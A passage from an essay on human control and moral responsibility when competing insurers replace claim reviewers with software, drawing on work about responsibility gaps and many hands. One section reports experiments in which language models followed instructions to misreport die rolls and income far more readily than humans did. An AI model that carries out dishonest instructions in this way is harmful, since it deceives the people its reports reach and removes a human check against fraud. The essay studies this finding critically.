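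Veluwenkamp points out that if reasons are the same for everyone, tracking cannot show who is responsible, because the reasons belong to no one in particular. He would use tracing for that. Baum and colleagues instead tie reasons to roles, so the head of the research group has a reason to see her students because she is their supervisor. They accept that this limits their account to cases where someone holds such a role. An industry has no equivalent of the group's head, so their account helps explain how each company can pass but provides no test for the market.

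Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, so they could come from legislators or designers instead of the operator. Whose reasons count matters a great deal for the insurers.

Shareholders want full review restored, but customers may not if competition passes the savings on to them as lower premiums. The market would then track customers' reasons fairly well, at the shareholders' expense. The claim that the market's outcome tracks nobody's reasons is therefore easiest to defend under the original figures, where the companies keep their savings and customers gain nothing.

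Citizens have the best claim, because they include shareholders, customers and people who are neither, such as the injured cyclist. But their reasons conflict, and Kozlovski (2025) adds in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that reasons do not always favour a single best option, even after someone has weighed them all. Reasonable people could disagree about whether payment within an hour is worth a few more errors. A test for the whole market therefore can't require one correct amount of review, but it can check whether the amount would change if people's reasons did.

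Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, suggest a way to rank people's reasons when they conflict. At a zebra crossing, they put pedestrians at the lowest level, followed by drivers, vehicle designers and, at the top, the road authority. The traffic system should respond to the lowest level whose reasons fit with those of every level above it. If a pedestrian crosses lawfully, an automated car stops even if its driver would rather not. If the pedestrian loiters to hold up the traffic, she loses her priority and the driver may honk or steer around her, but the car still won't hit her.

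In insurance, claimants would take the place of pedestrians, and the legislature would take the place of the road authority. Honest claimants, but not fraudsters, would take priority over the insurer's wish to save money. This would settle many individual claims, but it would be little help in deciding how many reviewers the market needs unless the legislature had taken a view on that.

### The control gap

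Baum and colleagues describe their aim as closing a *control gap*, which means making a system's risks morally acceptable instead of finding someone to blame after it does harm. The term comes from *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023), and *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) applies it to organisations as well. An agent has a control gap if its causal control "falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate". A drunk driver has one because he can still steer but puts others at unacceptable risk. A company may have one if it has outgrown its management structure.

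The insurance market cannot have a control gap in this sense, because it isn't an agent. Unlike a single company, ten rival insurers have no shared procedure for making decisions. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also place a duty to close gaps on "enablers", who include designers, manufacturers and regulators. They mention competition agencies, which shape the conditions in which companies operate.

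That gives a regulator a reason to look beyond individual companies. She might accept the risk from one insurer without full review, but not the combined risk from all ten. The companies would then be responsible for the gap.

### Putting the decisions to a collective

If citizens' reasons should count, someone has to find out what they are and combine them. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose to do this with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into one decision. They would give a collective a say in

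- whether anyone should build an AI system for a particular use at all
- which data developers collect, and how they label it
- the type of model and the objectives of its training
- the values it should follow
- whether it is good enough to deploy
- which sources and principles guide it once it is in use.

The collective would include everyone the system affects, often the whole public. People who lack technical knowledge could take advice from experts or let a civil society group represent them.

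Bachmann and colleagues treat a finished AI system as a kind of voting rule that takes a question and people's stated preferences and produces an answer. This lets them apply tests that social choice theorists use for elections. One test, *participation*, requires that nobody do worse by stating a preference than by staying silent. Another, *Pareto efficiency*, requires that the system not choose an outcome if everyone finds some possible alternative at least as good and someone finds it better. Few AI systems would pass such tests every time, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often a system fails.

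Whether the insurers' market passes the Pareto test depends on whose interests count. If only the ten companies count, it fails, because every company would be better off with review everywhere. If policyholders also count and lower premiums save them 40 million a year, it passes, because restoring review would leave them worse off. Pareto efficiency is a low bar, however, because an outcome can pass even if it is wonderful for one person and terrible for everyone else.

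A collective could also set limits before deployment. Suppose five groups each propose a maximum share of claims that software may settle wrongly: 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 10%. The median is 2%, and it stays at 2% even if the last group raises its figure to 50% to influence the result. This is why Bachmann and colleagues favour medians for choosing thresholds.

The collective would have an advantage over the ten boards because it would count all the harm. If one insurer asked to drop full review, the collective would compare a saving of 4 million with losses of 10 million, and could refuse. The insurer's nine rivals might have a say, since the decision affects them, but they might also vote against unobjectionable software just because it made a competitor more efficient.

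Timing is a bigger problem. Bachmann and colleagues' proposal does not cover monitoring after deployment, and the insurers dropped their reviewers long after the software came into use. The collective would have needed to foresee this and approve the software only for as long as people checked a certain share of its decisions.

### Whether markets ever tracked anyone's reasons

One could object that this holds markets to a standard meant for weapons and cars, which specific people build and deploy. Nobody decides what a whole market does, so Edward Lee's point that people can't lose control they never had seems to apply here too. Baum and colleagues limit their own account in a way that supports this objection.

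Traffic is a useful comparison because, like an economy, it has no owner or common purpose. Mecacci and colleagues still ask whether traffic as a whole is under meaningful human control, and their answer includes the road authority. They object to automated cars that speed as people do, partly because carmakers would in effect replace the legislature. Public rules let citizens' reasons influence drivers who would otherwise respond only to their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise count suitable social and legal rules as a necessary part of a system under meaningful human control.

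The table below uses the insurers' figures to show what regulation can add. It compares two ways a regulator could charge each company that drops full review. One charge is fixed at 9 million a year, and the other always equals the harm the company does to its nine rivals.

| Cost to each company when one drops review | Best for all ten | No charge | Fixed charge | Adjusted charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
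| 0.3 million | Drop | Drop | Keep | Drop |
| 1 million | Keep | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| 3.9 million | Keep | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| 5 million | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Both charges work at today's cost of 1 million. If better software cut the cost to 0.3 million, each company would gain 1 million a year from all ten dropping review, but the fixed charge would still stop them. Only the adjusted charge follows the companies' shared reasons in every row. A rule can therefore produce the right result for years without tracking anything. Regulation supplies tracking only if someone keeps measuring the harm and updating the rule.

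Regulation may also have relied on safeguards that were never written into law. Legislatures had little need to require human review of insurance claims when no insurer could settle a claim without a person. Once software can settle claims, insurers can remove the human reviewer without breaking any law.

The objection is right about the ten companies. They never had meaningful human control over their market, so they could not have lost it. The objection is a much weaker excuse for a legislature that could establish such control and doesn't. Between states, there may be no authority that could establish it, in which case an arms race would fail the standard with or without AI.

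### What an economy-wide test would measure

A test of human control over a whole economy would first have to specify whose reasons count. Otherwise almost any result would pass, because somebody usually wanted it.

It would then have to measure how much delegation changes when those reasons change. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, which depends on how closely a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons. The most informative changes affect other people but cost the companies nothing. Suppose researchers find that wrongly refused claims keep injured people out of work for months. If people check more of the software's refusals within a year, the market and its regulator together are responding to claimants' reasons. They aren't responding to those reasons if nothing changes until the insurers' own losses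 rise.

Tracing has to be measured differently, because an official listed as responsible on an organisation chart may understand very little. An inspector could send the same staged claim to all ten insurers and see whether the official notices that all ten systems made the same mistake. The inspector should also check whether the official can order a correction, and ask her beforehand whether she considers this part of her job.

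The same test would have to cover several industries at once. Insurers, lenders and hospitals might all buy software from one supplier, and that software might misread the same kind of document in all three industries. Each regulator could pass the test for its own industry while nobody noticed that the same people were losing their insurance payments, loans and treatment.

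## Who is responsible when every firm delegates

A head of claims may understand her company's software and accept that she is accountable for it, yet still be able to say truthfully that nothing her company did made a difference to the harm. A variation on the insurers' case shows how this can happen.

Suppose all ten insurers in a market tell their software to refuse any injury claim without a letter signed by a hospital doctor. Hospitals then replace signed letters with electronic ones, and the software, following its instructions, starts refusing valid claims. If at least five insurers still employed reviewers, the reviewers would see enough of these refusals to work out the cause and warn the whole market within days. With fewer than five, nobody would work it out for months. All ten have dropped review, so several hundred injured people cannot pay for treatment, and some never fully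 recover.

If any one of the ten companies had kept its reviewers, the other nine would still have dropped theirs and the same people would have suffered. Every board can make this argument, and if it excuses one board, it seems to excuse all ten.

### Too many contributors, or too little knowledge

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this sort of difficulty the *problem of many hands*. His *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) is about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. He thought it a mistake to blame only the person at the top, or the whole institution. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and whether she had acted willingly.

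In their 2015 book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem of many hands more strictly. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they reserve the term for cases where we can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but not any of its members.

Many hands can cause this trouble without any AI, whereas a *responsibility gap*, in the original sense, comes from the machine. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that keep learning while in use. Their makers and users cannot fully predict or control them, and we normally hold people responsible only for what they could know about and control. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional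 ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

A single insurer could produce a gap like that. Its software might learn to refuse certain claims because of a pattern that no reasonable test would have revealed. The insurer would have caused the harm by choosing to use the software, but it would have a decent excuse. With the hospital letters, anyone could have foreseen that a rule about signatures would sometimes go wrong, but no single company's choice decided the outcome.

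Competition can combine the two problems. Ten insurers might rush to adopt learning software that none of them fully understands, then dismiss the people who would have noticed it behaving oddly. Each board could then say that it did not know, and that knowing would have changed nothing. But ignorance is a weaker excuse when the board dismissed the people who could have told it. Thompson (2014) also argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that executives can be at fault without having foreseen a particular mistake, because some kinds of failure are common enough that any competent official should expect them and take precautions.

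*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the responsibility gap into at least four problems, which can arise even if no machine learns.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could appear among the insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame for wrongdoing | Every board has an excuse for the untreated injuries |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to each other | A claims manager cannot tell an injured cyclist why the software refused her |
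| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | The regulator relied on a supplier's experts and cannot explain why she allowed the software |
| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Each board watches its own costs, and nobody thinks the market's early warnings are their job |

Closing one of these gaps can leave another open. If a court found all ten boards culpable, the cyclist might still not learn why the software refused her claim.

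### When six decisions were enough

Under the most familiar test of causation, an act causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. By that test, none of the ten companies caused the injuries. But the test gives an absurd result in a case from *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009). Three walkers lift a fallen tree off a trapped jogger, though any two of them could have done it. By the test, none of them caused the rescue, yet it would be strange to say that none of them helped.

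Braham and van Hees instead use a test from legal theory called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that act. Each walker passes because each belongs to a pair that could have lifted the tree. Among the ten insurers, any six decisions to drop review were enough to produce the harm and any five were not. Each company's decision belongs to at least one such set of six, so all ten caused the harm.

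Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome she helped cause only if she also chose for herself and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Unusually, they don't require that she could have prevented the outcome, only that she could have avoided being one of its causes. In their example, two snipers shoot the same victim at the same moment, and the second would have fired whatever the first did. The victim would still have died if the first sniper had held his fire, but that sniper would not have helped cause the death.

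To make this exact, they give each choice an *avoidance potential*, the number of situations the other players might realistically create in which the choice would not be a cause of the outcome. Each insurer realistically faces only one situation, in which all nine rivals drop review, because dropping it is profitable whatever anyone else does. A company that keeps its reviewers in that situation is not a cause of the injuries, so keeping review scores one, while dropping it scores zero. A company is responsible if it could reasonably have been expected to make a higher-scoring choice.

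Keeping review would have cost each of the nine solvent companies 3 million a year. If that is a reasonable amount to pay to avoid taking part in something that leaves people disabled, all nine are responsible. Braham and van Hees prove a general version of this for the tragedy of the commons. If every user had an acceptable way of holding back that would have kept them from being a cause of the ruin, at least one user is responsible for it. If, in addition, every user's act was a cause, all of them are responsible.

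#### Where a gap remains

Braham and van Hees leave it to moral theory to decide what we can reasonably demand, but they say that a driver who hands his car to an armed robber is not responsible for the bank robbery that follows.

The financially weak insurer had more options than the driver. It could not keep all fifty reviewers, because it fails if it loses more than 7 million a year and keeping them all would cost it 9 million. But it could have kept a small team for half a million a year, lost 6.5 million and survived. If that team could have done its share in spotting the problem with the letters, the insurer's weakness does not excuse it for failing to keep one.

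Now suppose that a small team would have been useless and that all ten companies were equally weak. Any company that kept review while the others dropped it would go bankrupt, so each has a good excuse for dropping it. Yet if all ten had kept it, none would have lost anything. This comes very close to the problem of many hands in van de Poel's strict sense, but ten rivals without a shared procedure for making decisions may not be a group that anyone can hold responsible.

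A responsibility gap can also remain if nobody could have known about the danger. Braham and van Hees assume that players know the outcome of every combination of choices, but not what the others will choose. Their result therefore does not cover learning software with a fault nobody could have foreseen.

Responsibility also depends on who was expected to act. If a man forgets to water his neighbour's plant and it dies, the plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, but we don't hold her responsible because nobody expected her to. An insurance regulator is different because watching the market is her job. If the law allowed her to require human review and she did not, she shares responsibility with the ten boards.

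It can also be hard to say who is responsible for a decision within a single company. Braham and van Hees discuss an example from Philip Pettit in which three workers must decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They vote separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether they can bear the loss, and they will give up the pay if a majority says yes to each question. Each worker says no to a different question, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But every question gets two yes votes, so the sacrifice goes ahead. Three directors could drop human review in the same way. Pettit concluded that only the group was responsible. Braham and van Hees reply that this depends on whether we can fairly expect a member to vote against what she believes on one question to stop a result she opposes.

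### "If we did not, someone else would"

In the original insurers' case, a board that says its decision made no difference is wrong, because each decision to drop review added 10 million a year to the market's losses, whatever the other companies did. Galvin and Harris (2014) describe collective-action problems as cases where no single act does harm but many together do a lot, as with car journeys and climate change. The original insurers' case doesn't fit that description, but the case of the hospital letters does, so there the excuse needs a moral answer as well as a factual one.

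In a 1975 essay, the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who enter a village where a hundred people are about to eat, and each steal one person's lunch. The next week the bandits, troubled by what they have done, each take one bean from every villager's bowl instead. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, so the villagers go just as hungry, although none of them could notice the loss of one bean. Glover thought it absurd to say that the new method made the theft harmless. He held that we should count each person's fraction of the harm even if it is too small for anyone to notice.

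This does not fully settle the threshold case, where one more company adds nothing once six have dropped review. Derek Parfit addressed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using the example of two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act makes nobody worse off by itself. On his test, the group that did the harm together is the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Any five of the insurers would meet that description, so the test confirms that the companies did harm together but doesn't identify which five.

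Parfit also warned against ignoring small chances of making a large difference. Real boards rarely know what all their rivals will do, so they usually learn only afterwards whether the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose the untreated injuries cost their victims 500 million a year, and a board thinks there is a 1% chance that exactly five of its rivals will drop review. If the board drops review too, its decision does an expected 5 million a year in harm to the victims, for a gain of 3 million.

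The excuse sometimes means that a rival would take the business. An insurer might argue that if it kept its reviewers and raised its prices, its customers would leave for companies without reviewers. Glover took this version more seriously, but thought that anyone relying on it should also count the side effects of refusing, such as encouraging others to refuse. Those effects could matter a great deal for the insurers, since five refusals would have prevented the injuries.

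A board might instead argue that competition left it no choice. The nine solvent companies cannot say this, since each would have survived if it had kept review. Whether the weak insurer dropped review voluntarily depends on which account of voluntariness one accepts, but it is also answerable for whether it supported a rule binding all ten companies. Supporting such a rule would not have put it at a disadvantage to its rivals, so if it opposed one, competition does not explain why.

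### A duty to organise

Stephanie Collins argues in her work on group duties that a group with no way of making decisions cannot have duties as a group, because it cannot decide to carry them out. But its members can each have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that could act. Ten boards may therefore have no joint duty to keep human review, while each has a duty to respond if a rival proposes an agreement, or to ask the regulator for a rule if competition law makes an agreement risky.

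According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, van de Poel and his colleagues call groups in this position "occasional collections", meaning groups that have no common aim but that we can reasonably expect to organise themselves to prevent harm. These duties to organise are easier to judge than responsibility for the final outcome, because an investigator could check which boards came to the meeting and which lobbied against the rule. They are also modest, because a board that did its best and failed has done its duty even if the claimants are no better off.

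Thompson would go further. After a disaster, he wants an independent investigation to find out who did what and which faults lay in the organisation's design. Named overseers should then be responsible, before the next failure, for monitoring that design and correcting it. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals and for describing failures in the passive voice, as in "information was not shared", which left readers unable to tell whose job needed to change.

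In the insurers' case, such an overseer might work for the regulator and track how many reviewers remain across the market. Thompson admits the irony of adding more people to solve the problem of many hands. But if the warnings failed again, everyone would know who should answer for it. The overseer would need enough power to act on what she saw, because otherwise she would only take the blame for failures she couldn't prevent.

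### Whether delegating makes people less honest

The boards discussed so far all knew what they were doing and said so. Delegation might also change what people are willing to ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested this. In the main task, people saw ten die rolls and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

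In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Among people who had to write an exact rule for every number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6", about 75% asked for honest reports. That share fell to about 50% when people chose example data to train the program, and to about 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

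The last figure depends partly on how the researchers counted. The dial had seven settings, and they counted only the one at the far end as honest, so someone who turned it slightly towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But the main results held when they used the size of the reported numbers instead, and when they changed the dial's labels. In a second study of 801 people, about 600 could choose whether to delegate. About half of them did, and they behaved much like the people who had to delegate in the first study.

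Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people do not have to ask for it explicitly. For example, few insurance managers would write a rule telling software to refuse valid claims from injured cyclists, but many might set a target for lower payouts and not ask how the software meets it.

People did not clearly behave worse because the agent was a machine. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from a machine than from a person. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, participants intended machine agents to declare about 83% of the income and human agents 85%.

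The larger difference was in how often the agents obeyed. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although they lost money by refusing. The language models complied about 95% of the time in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Explicitly forbidding the model to misreport was the most effective safeguard, but someone had to write that prohibition for each task.

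An insurer that replaces its reviewers with AI may therefore lose people who would refuse a bad order as well as people who notice mistakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a related danger in long chains of AI agents, each passing work to the next. An agent may carry out any instruction that breaks no fixed rule, becoming "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor".

These experiments involved small sums and no competitors, so they do not show that rivalry makes delegation less honest. Delegation can also improve behaviour, as in the group game where people who used programs contributed more to a common pot. The temptation is also not new. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment in which people chose human agents to decide how much to give away. They tended to pick those who would give least, and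 donations fell.

### Who takes the blame and who pays

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

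In 2018 an Uber test car running self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was partly at fault. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against inattention, which is common in people who watch a machine that nearly always works.

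An insurer could create a crumple zone without meaning to. Suppose it keeps one reviewer and requires her to approve 1,000 refusals in an eight-hour day. That gives her 29 seconds per file, whereas the old reviewers had 24 minutes. After the scandal over the hospital letters, her name is on every refusal. An investigator trying to establish responsibility should ask who set her quota.

A company can be liable in civil law as well as its employee. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the chatbot on its website had given the passenger wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By similar reasoning, each insurer would be liable if its own software refused a valid claim.

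The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. It makes manufacturers liable, even if they were not at fault, when a defective product causes death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data. Purely financial losses do not count, so a refused insurance payment would not be enough by itself. An injured claimant who got worse without treatment would still have to show that the software was defective, even though it had followed the insurer's own rule about signatures.

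Neither the ruling nor the directive covers the decision to drop review. The reviewers at one company would have helped claimants at the other nine, but an insurer has no contract with its rivals' customers and usually owes them no warning. A law could impose such a duty, and a court could then use the NESS test to treat all ten companies as causes. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that new liability rules are not enough if people's practices stay the same. For example, an insurer might buy cover against lawsuits and carry on as before.

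#### Whether the gaps matter

Some philosophers think the search for responsible people starts from a false worry. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility takes several forms, and that at least one usually applies after a machine does harm. For example, we might ask someone to explain herself or make changes without blaming her. Peter Königs (2022) allows that responsibility gaps might exist but doubts that anyone has shown why they would be a serious problem. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the dispute to an older one about how much attitudes such as resentment and blame matter to responsibility.

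Baum and colleagues partly agree with Tigard. They argue that someone who delegates to an AI agent must answer for the harm it does even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Delegating means giving up control over single actions, so a theory that required such control would create a responsibility gap whenever someone delegated. Having to answer means having to give one's reasons, and does not by itself make a person blameworthy. On this view, the cyclist could question someone at her own insurer, but a head of claims can answer only for her own company's precautions.

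Königs has a good point about prevention. A charge on companies that drop review changes their decision whether or not anyone deserves blame, and a compensation fund could pay for treatment without waiting for a verdict. His doubt is less convincing where no charge or fund exists, because boards that expect no charge or blame have little reason to be careful.

### Responsibility and control

Even if ten human boards are responsible for the injuries, that does not show that humans were in control all along. On Braham and van Hees's account, a person can be responsible for a harm she had no power to prevent, because she could have stayed out of it, as in the sniper case. Each solvent board could have kept its own reviewers, but no board acting alone could have kept the market's warnings going or can restore them now.

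We also can't tell whether humans have lost control from the fact that nobody is to blame. Suppose an unforeseeable fault causes one insurer's software to refuse a thousand valid claims on a Monday. Auditors notice on Tuesday, the company corrects the software that evening, and everyone has their money by Friday. Nobody did anything wrong, and the people in charge never lost control.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced with two, one about knowledge and one about control, which it calls "control misalignments". Responsibility and control should also be examined separately in the insurers' case. An inquiry into the hospital letters should ask what each board knew, what it could have done, and whether it helped or hindered a common rule. A regulator who wants to know whether anyone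 still controls the market should instead ask how long the next such mistake would last and who could stop it.
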